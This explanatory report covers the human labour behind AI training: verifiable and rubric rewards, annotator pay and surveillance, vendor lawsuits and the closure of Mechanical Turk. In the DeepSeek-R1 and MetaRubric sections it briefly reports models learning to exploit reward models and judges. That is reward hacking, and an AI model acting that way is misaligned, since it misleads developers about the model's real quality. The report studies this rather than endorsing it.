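|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Model and people | 87% | 77% |
| Model and people, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

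People set the standard, which probably gave them an advantage. Volkov and colleagues also concluded from their work on ImageNet that people and models label images better together than separately.

Developers can use a small number of human choices to correct a model judge's bias. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), this worked better than simply mixing human labels with a larger number of AI labels.

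### Rewards from answer checkers and test suites

With verifiable rewards, an answer checker or a set of tests replaces the reward model, so developers don't have to decide whose preferences to rely on.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method widely known. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting from a base model and using no demonstrations at this stage. The researchers told the model only to write out its reasoning and then its final answer. For each question it wrote 16 answers, and the program gave each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the right format. The training method then compared the answers with one another:

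advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model can answer only some of the time.

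R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, and annotators didn't have to judge any of them. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking its most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although no one had given it examples of rechecking during this training.

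R1-Zero's base model had probably already been trained on some examples of reasoning, since its pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a capable base model can learn to reason much better without paid demonstrations, but not that it could have done so without human writing.

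DeepSeek deliberately avoided using reward models for reasoning, because it had found that models learned to exploit them during long training. Its checkable questions for the final R1 model came from a limited range of subjects:

- 26,000 mathematics questions whose answer was a number, expression or equation
- 17,000 programming contest problems and 8,000 bugs from real software, with tests for the code
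- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, mostly in chemistry and biology
- 15,000 logic problems and puzzles

The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to verify. A program can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, but not one in ordinary prose. Multiple-choice answers are easy to check, but a random guess among four to eight options earns the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

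People still have to supply the questions and a reliable way to check them. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose original tests were not public, so it had a model write programs to generate new tests. It checked these tests against contestants' programs instead of paying people to write an answer key. It threw out tests that gave wrong results for programs known to be correct, and kept those that exposed mistakes in programs known to be wrong.

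### What the final DeepSeek-R1 model added

R1-Zero's reasoning mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, and its reinforcement learning had covered little besides reasoning. To fix these problems, DeepSeek brought demonstrations and preferences back into training.

Annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used their versions as examples to rewrite much more of it, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on thousands of these rewrites before training it further with the answer checkers.

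The improved model then wrote about 600,000 of the demonstrations for the next round of fine-tuning, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers. Another 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and included some data from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Models added written reasoning to some of the outputs, and annotators then checked them.

The last stage combined answer checkers with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons in which DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer, judging each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers to reduce length bias. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek added the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps,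 because more steps with these rewards could lead the model to exploit them.

| Test | R1-Zero | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The extra stages hardly changed the mathematics score and lowered the science score, but made the model much better at following instructions and answering open-ended requests. Part of the gain on ArenaHard may come from training the model to suit that kind of judging, because a model scores the test and DeepSeek-V3 had used the same judging format to make the training comparisons.

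### A rubric as a reward

A program can't check medical advice the way it checks a sum, so a rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions that a model can answer separately.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. A paediatrician might write the four criteria below. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls to avoid.

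| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help now | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to measure the temperature accurately | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids suggesting medicine without a doctor's advice | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

A model judges each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of those the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all four:

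Answer A: (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66

Answer B: (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66

The rewards are equal, although B omits what the parent most needs to know. If the paediatrician raises the first weight to 3, A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.39. Writing a good rubric therefore means listing the faults and deciding how much each one matters. A verifiable reward is the simplest case, with a single criterion that a program can check.

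Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at the data vendor Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 health conversations. They tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, HealthBench, for which physicians had written the scoring criteria:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a model's overall rating | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to consult | 31.7% |
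| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but the physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. It might therefore cost less to have experts write or approve good answers and let a model write the criteria. However, *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports that a benchmark called RubricBench showed a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics. The HealthBench scores may also overstate the benefit of rubric training in general, because the test itself used rubrics.

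In all three rubric rows of that table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than the weighted sum across their experiments, and that fixed weights were hard to tune, as one might expect from how easily the two answers about the baby came out equal.

### Writing criteria that a model can apply

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), from the data vendor Surge AI, describes the work of rubric writers in more detail. Its example is a user who wants to improve their Spanish and fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in that language. A criterion that takes the request literally could reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, so Surge's experts restated what the user wanted, and why, before writing any criteria.

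The experts also tested each criterion on the model that would apply it. The expert graded an answer by hand and checked that the model gave the same verdict, then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the model's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model marked "his heart" as alliteration, so the expert had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants counted. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

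Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. On new prompts, the share of criteria it met rose by 15.5 percentage points, almost to the level of a model about 60 times as large that hadn't had this training. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests. Surge sells this kind of expert work, and these gains alone don't show that experts had to write the criteria.

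A rubric with many criteria gives the model credit for partial success, so meeting 28 of 30 scores much higher than meeting 15. Meeting every criterion is rare. Even a model that met each of 20 criteria 95% of the time would meet all 20 only 36% of the time, if its failures were independent. On Surge's public test, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks.

Training can be cheap once the criteria exist. In *Autorubric* (2026), judging the answers for a small training run cost about $12. The number of held-out answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The average score during training improved for three passes through the data, then declined.

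But the judge is still a model, and training can exploit its mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a failure called vacuous credit, in which judges give high scores for a criterion when the answer lacks the required information. Checking explicitly for that information and adapting the rubrics during training improved results on medical tasks.

Rubrics can be useful even where a program can check the answer, because a model may reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

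### When the crowd uses a language model

Language models also took over simpler labelling. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions for labelling tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by whether a tweet was about content moderation. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

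Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with trained political science students, using only texts that two students had labelled the same way. They therefore replaced crowd workers but still relied on people for ground truth. ChatGPT agreed with itself on 91% to 97% of texts, while pairs of students agreed on 79% and pairs of crowd workers on 56%. But two runs of the same model are more like one person answering twice than like two independent annotators. ChatGPT's labels could be consistent but wrong, and on one task with only two possible labels, its accuracy was 59%.

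Workers could save time by using the same tools. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to shorten medical abstracts. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries, or 46%, as machine-written. It gave 15 of the 46, or 33%, at least a 98% probability of being machine-written.

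Records of workers' typing supported the result. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the program classified all five as human. But the sample was small, and the plausible range for even the lower estimate ran from 20% to 45%. Summarising is also unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the rate may not apply to other tasks.

If workers paste in a model's answers, the buyer pays human prices for labels that the model could supply directly. This also undermines majority voting, which relies on workers making independent mistakes. If three workers label each item and 33% to 46% of workers paste in the same model's answer, at least two of the three votes would come from the model on 25% to 44% of items, and its answer would win. Much of the apparent agreement between people would then be repeated output from one model. Such labels are especially misleading for testing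 AI judges, because a model would score well for matching answers that a similar model had written.

Later evidence suggests that participants' use of AI depends greatly on where researchers recruit them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an online survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses from the research platform Prolific but over 80% of those from Mechanical Turk. When they asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also led to worse answers. They could not confirm who had used AI, and answering a survey is a different task from labelling.

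This uncertainty also harms honest workers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds reported finding some written by language models, which they most often identified by a style that seemed artificial. Of these 44 researchers, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers. A worker who happened to write in a polished, generic style could therefore lose payment and future work.

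Data vendors forbid annotators to use AI because they sell verified human expertise. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about professionals who train AI, describes how hard this ban can be to enforce. A retail expert working for the vendor Mercor had to write requests that a model would fail. As the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her requests harder. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, make it sound more human.

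## Who the annotators were, and how they were paid and treated

The retail expert who hid her use of chatbots was selling professional knowledge. The crowd workers who sorted ImageNet's photographs had sold a few seconds of attention at a time. Annotators' pay, and how much say they had over the work, depended largely on how they got it:

- Crowd workers chose their own tasks on a marketplace such as Mechanical Turk.
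- Employees of outsourcing firms worked set shifts, in countries such as Kenya and India, on whatever the firm's clients sent.
- Contractors of data vendors worked as freelancers on projects that the vendor assigned.
- Professionals usually worked for data vendors on similar terms, but got the work because of their expertise.

### Americans and Indians on Mechanical Turk

For *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis surveyed 1,000 crowd workers from 66 countries in February 2010. 46.8% lived in the United States and 34% in India. In earlier surveys, 70–80% had been American, because Amazon paid workers without a US bank account only in gift cards. Shortly before the 2010 survey, it had begun to pay Indian workers in rupees.

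The survey paid 10 cents, so it reached only people willing to answer for that amount. *Ethics and tactics*, an essay on crowd work, cites other surveys in which the Indian share rose from 5% in November 2008 to 46% in February 2010. The later figure is well above Ipeirotis's for the same month. By early 2016, 80% of surveyed workers lived in the US and 16% in India, according to Pew Research Center. ImageNet's builders therefore did most of their hiring while the Indian share of workers was rising fast, and later projects probably drew on a workforce based more in the US.

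American respondents were more often women, and most used the site to supplement other income. Indian respondents were more often men and more likely to rely on it as a main source of income. More than 55% of them reported an income below $10,000 a year. In both countries, most people spent a day or less per week on the site and often earned less than $20 a week, though a few made more than $1,000 a month.

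### What an hour of crowd work paid

Sorokin and Forsyth calculated that their image-labelling tasks paid between $0.41 and $1.07 an hour in 2008. Ipeirotis's survey paid 10 cents and took three minutes on average, which works out to $2 an hour, although he put it at $1.66. The US federal minimum wage was then $7.25.

These figures divide the price of a task by the time it took, which leaves out much of a crowd worker's day. Suppose a worker searches for five minutes, finishes a ten-minute task for 50 cents, and then spends five minutes on another task before discovering that its "submit" button doesn't work. The finished task paid $3 an hour, but the rate falls to $2 counting the broken task, and to $1.50 counting the search as well. If the requester then rejects the finished task, the worker earns nothing for the 20 minutes.

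Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, measured this with a browser add-on. It recorded when 2,676 workers accepted, submitted or gave up 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The researchers counted working time in three ways:

| Working time | Median worker's hourly pay |
|---|---|
| From accepting each task to submitting it or giving it up | $1.77 |
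| The same, but counting overlapping tasks only once | $2.11 |
| The same, plus gaps of up to a minute between tasks | $1.99 |

Tasks overlapped because workers often accepted several at once, before anyone else could take them. Even the last row leaves out longer searches, such as the five-minute one in the example, so it probably overstates pay. By the first method, only 4.2% of workers averaged more than the federal minimum wage.

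Workers lost the most time on tasks they gave up on, which took 45,778 of the 143,981 recorded hours and paid nothing. Hara and colleagues could not observe why workers gave up, but they mention possible reasons such as poor instructions and broken pages. Some of this time was probably not work. Half of these tasks lasted less than 30 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, which suggests that some workers left a task open and forgot about it.

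The workers earned about $256,000 in total, or $1.78 an hour over all the recorded hours. Their hourly pay was not much higher, at $2.61, over only the hours they spent on tasks they submitted.

Workers seem to have lost much less pay to rejections. Hara and colleagues knew the outcome of about a million tasks, and requesters had rejected only 0.6% of them. But some workers may have abandoned tasks they feared would be rejected, to protect their approval rating, so the risk of rejection may account for some of the time they lost on unfinished tasks.

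The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, while the median worker earned $2. The figures differ because the average counts every requester equally, though one posted 405,709 tasks and 3,667 posted only one each, and many of the largest batches paid badly. Copying text from images paid a median of $1.13 an hour, while evaluating videos paid $10.30.

Logs like these are better evidence of pay than workers' memories. But the workers in the data had chosen to install the add-on, which was designed to show them their hourly pay, so they may not have been typical. Half of them recorded fewer than 130 tasks, so the median describes a fairly casual user rather than someone who depended on the site for a living.

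### Turkopticon and ghost work

Requesters differed so much that workers needed to know which ones to avoid. Amazon showed requesters each worker's approval rating but gave workers little comparable information about requesters. In 2008 two student researchers, Lily Irani and Six Silberman, created Turkopticon as a class project so that workers could rate requesters. Krista Pawloski, who became one of its lead organisers, describes how it grew into a worker-led organisation in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times. She writes that the group has gathered more than half a million reviews of requesters and helped over 1,000 workers with mistaken suspensions.

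A suspended worker lost access to every requester at once. Kauffman, another organiser, blames some suspensions on faulty algorithms and others on security rules that could ban relatives who shared an internet connection. Computer Weekly reported that Turkopticon gathered 305 reports in about two weeks during one wave of suspensions linked to Amazon's payment system. These reports show that the problem was real, but they can't establish how common it was because they come only from workers who found the group's form.

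Workers often knew little about what they were helping to build. Requesters could use pseudonyms, and Pawloski had to guess the client when a task required her to say "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times. In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri popularised the term "ghost work" for paid work that people do behind services that appear automatic. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* summarises a related criticism by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that Mechanical Turk was designed to turn people into components of software.

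Ghost work is work done by people who are hidden from view, whatever they are paid. A well-paid doctor who writes rubrics under a confidentiality agreement is doing ghost work. But being hidden can help keep pay low, because workers who don't know one another or the client have trouble bargaining.

### Labelling harmful text in Kenya

Outsourced staff had an employer and a monthly salary, but they couldn't skip unpleasant tasks as easily as crowd workers could. Perrigo (2023) investigated one such project for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in detail. About three dozen people labelled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

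Their labels trained a program to detect harmful text, and OpenAI built that program into ChatGPT. This labelling was separate from the comparisons that trained ChatGPT's reward model. At least some workers evidently knew that OpenAI was the client, because one asked its researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous.

Perrigo reviewed payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed several points:

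| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and in some cases only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of supervisors and checkers. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty.

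All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading about the abuse of a child. Four accounts are too few to establish how common such harm was in a team of about 36, but payslips and contracts are strong evidence about pay.

Sama stopped the work eight months early. It said this was because OpenAI had asked it, in a separate pilot project, to collect images, some of them in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Managers gave Sama's staff another reason, the publicity from an earlier TIME story about Sama's moderators for Facebook. That story also led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*.

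Most of the labellers moved to work that didn't pay the $70 monthly bonus, and others lost their jobs. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one told Perrigo.

### Waiting and monitoring at data vendors

American annotators earned more per hour, but they often weren't paid for all the hours they worked. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Communications Workers of America published in 2025 with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. These workers did tasks for large technology companies through chains of contracting firms. One worker, for example, rated the quality of Google's search results.

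Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. But 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they got paid when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average $11.76 an hour. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

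Many also had trouble doing the job well, with 87% regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. Inadequate training and time can affect the quality of human feedback as well as working conditions.

Of the workers surveyed, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own. A union that hopes to organise these workers helped run the survey, and 160 people can't represent the whole US workforce. But the survey shows that low and irregular pay was not confined to poorer countries.

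Scale AI, which had supplied annotators for some of OpenAI's early work, recruits freelancers through its Outlier platform. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale in December 2024. He alleged that Scale had promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut or refuse payment when work ran over a time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that software periodically took screenshots of workers' computers, and that Scale moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims.

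In Europe, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale on 27 October 2026, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on them. In the complaints, noyb says that up to 19 trackers record Outlier workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session. Workers must also submit identity documents and a video of their face.

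Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said it disclosed these practices and workers agreed to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). As of early November, no regulator had found any wrongdoing. Vendors have a real reason to monitor annotators, since some secretly paste in a chatbot's answers. But a worker's agreement means less if refusing would mean losing the job, and recording keystrokes doesn't prove that the worker came up with the answer.

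Professionals' conditions could also change during a project, as when Mercor cut the retail expert's time per task, even though professionals should have more bargaining power because fewer people can replace them. There is much less evidence about professionals' pay than about crowd workers' pay. Advertised rates, like those Scale allegedly promised, don't account for unpaid waiting or work that runs over the allotted time.

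Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal in April that Mercor's workers had also filed at least seven class actions in the weeks after a data breach, over how the company collected and exposed personal information.

### Employees or independent contractors

Many of these disputes depend on whether an annotator is an employee. US minimum wage law does not protect independent contractors, which is how crowd workers and vendors' freelancers have generally worked. Kauffman points out that the US has no comprehensive federal law for data workers, so the outcome depends heavily on state law.

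California's ABC test is one of the stricter rules. It treats a worker as an employee unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. The second condition is difficult for a data vendor to meet because producing labelled data is its usual business. McKinney's lawsuit relied on this test.

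Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the case, and a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale did not admit liability, so the settlement doesn't establish that annotators are employees. But King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, argues that Scale's willingness to pay shows how hard the test would have been to pass.

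A similar case against Mercor began in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026. By June, the company had asked the judge to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of the court (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Both lawsuits show what workers object to, but a complaint is one side's account, and neither a settlement nor private arbitration tests it in public.

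The European Union's Platform Work Directive, agreed in 2024, gave member states until December 2026 to introduce national rules on platform workers' employment status and on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess work. It applies to microtask platforms, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Annotators' rights under the directive depend on the law their country passes. EU data protection law already applies to monitoring, and noyb based its complaints on that law. When Sama worked for OpenAI, Kenya had no universal minimum wage but set minimums for particular jobs.

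### The end of Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026. Amazon told existing users in its *FAQs* that the change would not affect them. On the same day, Amazon closed two related labelling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, to new customers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

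Less than four weeks later, Amazon announced in a banner that it would close Mechanical Turk itself for good on 30 September. Its only explanation was that it regularly reviews its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment". Kauffman writes that only a fraction of users saw the banner and that most of the workers she encountered learned the news from one another. Two days after the news broke, Amazon sent an email that thanked workers and urged them to update their payment details.

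The site closed on schedule. Pawloski, who had worked there since 2008, called the moment "bittersweet, but not unexpected", because Amazon had for years let competitors such as Outlier, Mercor and Prolific take its business. Dozens of workers contacted her after the announcement. She told reporters that some insurance and travel companies still used the site and had 35 days to find alternatives.

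The Next Web connects the closure with AI's ability to do tasks that once needed a person, and many workers were already using chatbots for those tasks. Amazon has not confirmed this or blamed its competitors. But it restricted the two related services at the same time, which suggests that it was retreating from human labelling more generally, not just from an old website.

### Flexible income and exploitation

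People who defend this kind of work compare it with what annotators could otherwise earn. Pawloski began on maternity leave and went full time in 2012, after losing her job, so that she could care for a son with special needs. She said the work offered meaningful income and flexible hours, and that people could do it from home or on a phone. Ipeirotis thought even $1,000 a month was satisfactory pay for workers in India, given the tasks available. Sama says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Its Kenyan staff objected when it took the OpenAI work away.

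Critics argue that workers had little choice and that buyers could have paid much more. When illness led Kauffman to Mechanical Turk, few employers offered remote work. Amazon and its supporters argued that the site was never meant to provide a full-time job, or that workers were free to refuse low pay. Kauffman replies that she "had no meaningful choice". Pawloski valued the flexibility but says that many workers earned pennies while training the algorithms that would replace them.

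The two positions are compatible. If people keep returning to a job, that is good evidence that it beats their alternatives, but people with poor alternatives will also accept unfair pay. The pay can also compare less well with local wages than defenders suggest. Sama's junior labellers, who read descriptions of abuse, took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, presumably before tax, so the labellers earned roughly the minimum for an ordinary office job.

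Flexibility is also a weak defence of unpaid waiting, docked pay and unexplained suspensions, since none of these practices gives a worker more freedom. It is a stronger defence of low prices for simple tasks, because buyers might not have posted some of them at a higher price. But 962 of the requesters in Hara and colleagues' data paid above the US minimum wage and still posted more than ten tasks each, so at least some buyers could afford to pay properly.

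## How far current language models depend on paid human input

In 2026 Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, and investors doubled the valuation of the data vendor Mercor to $20 billion. The closure suggests that AI needs annotators less, and the valuation suggests that it needs them more. Both can be true, because there are at least four ways to measure a model's dependence on paid human input:

- the number of judgements people make for it, such as comparisons or the criteria in a rubric
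- the money its developer spends on them
- the human share of the training signal, meaning the proportion of all the judgements used in training that people made themselves
- the loss without them, meaning how much worse the model would be if the developer removed the human work or gave it to another model

Suppose a developer trains a medical assistant using 1 million human comparisons that cost $2 each. For the next version, it instead buys 10,000 rubrics at $1,000 each, with 20 criteria per rubric. Each version writes 1.6 million answers during training. A reward model scores each of the first version's answers once. A model judge checks each of the second version's answers against 20 criteria, for a total of 32 million checks.

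| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost | $2 million | $10 million |
| Human share of all judgements | 38% | 0.6% |

The number of human judgements falls by four-fifths and their share drops to 0.6%, but the cost rises fivefold. To measure how much the experts' rubrics matter, the developer would have to train another version with rubrics written by a model. If that version did just as well, the $10 million spent on the experts' rubrics was wasted, but if it gave dangerous advice, their rubrics were essential.

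The human share was already small in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments. Annotators made at most about 3% of the judgements, but the reward model learned from their choices what to reward.

### Rubrics, recorded tasks and simulated offices

By 2025 developers were buying much more than comparisons. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, describes vendors paying thousands of lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write rubrics. Some said it was not unusual to spend ten hours or more on a single rubric.

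The scoring criteria for a single Snorkel AI task can run to several pages, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). When two reviewers give the same answer different scores, Snorkel uses the disagreement to find faults in the criteria. Snorkel's first product was software that reduced the work of labelling data. In 2025 it switched to selling finished datasets, and tens of thousands of experts now write tasks for it.

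Developers also pay experts for problems that their models can't yet solve, and these become harder to write as models improve. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo describes an expert who could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model failed. The expert found this harder with GPT-5, released in 2025.

Data companies also sell recordings of people at work. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese news feature based partly on anonymous sources, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions in an app. A complete recording of a professional task can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). That sum would have bought nearly 100,000 image labels at the price Sorokin and Forsyth paid in 2008.

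A simulated workplace lets a model practise such tasks itself. In one of 虎嗅网's examples, a manager writes only that they want to go to Shanghai next week to meet someone. The model has to search messages to find out who, check the calendar and book the trip. The vendor therefore has to build a mailbox, calendar and booking system that respond as real software would when the model sends an email or changes a record. These also have to return to their starting state before each new attempt.

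The vendor also needs a way to grade the result. A program can confirm that an email was sent, but the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked an attachment. Deciding whether the trip suits the manager takes judgement, so experts write a rubric, which can have more than 100 criteria for some tasks.

Some vendors buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to make the simulations realistic. Mercor bought a startup, Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Mercor's chief executive in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

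Vendors also sell evaluations, which measure a model without training it. Mercor builds private benchmarks for companies, because a model can do well on public ones and still break a particular company's rules. UniPat, a Chinese vendor, turned the judgements of medical, financial and legal experts into 3,213 test cases with about 22 criteria each. Scale AI has a reason to find weaknesses in the models its evaluations test, because it hopes developers will then buy the missing data from it.

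### A million hours of rubric writing

People in the data industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, containing millions of criteria in total. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours. If each of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons took two minutes, roughly what annotators spent on each comparison of Reddit summaries for OpenAI, they would have taken about 47,000 hours in total. The rubrics would therefore take about 20 times as long, though the number of judgements may be similar.

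This estimate is rough because ten hours may not be typical, and the people who gave the order figures work in an industry that benefits from high demand.

Developers can also expand the data they buy. According to 虎嗅网, a developer that buys 100,000 items may rewrite them in different forms to reach a total of 300,000. Only a third of the items then come directly from the vendor, although all of them are based on its work.

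### Vendors' revenue and developers' spending

| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion in 2024 | $15 billion sought in 2025 |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | About $29 billion in June 2025 |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion in November 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | $375 million a year, at its September 2026 rate | $3.5 billion in September 2026 |

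Handshake, which began as a job site for students, entered the business in 2025. The Information reported that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million that January.

These annual rates are usually one recent month's figure multiplied by 12, so they can make a growing company look larger than it has been so far. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that Mercor's rate passed $2 billion in June 2026. That implies about $167 million for the month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the first half of the year.

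About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) takes these figures from The Information's report on a financial document. By these figures, contractors received about $410 million. At Mercor's average 2025 rate of $95 an hour, that would pay for 4.3 million hours, or about 4,100 people working full time for six months.

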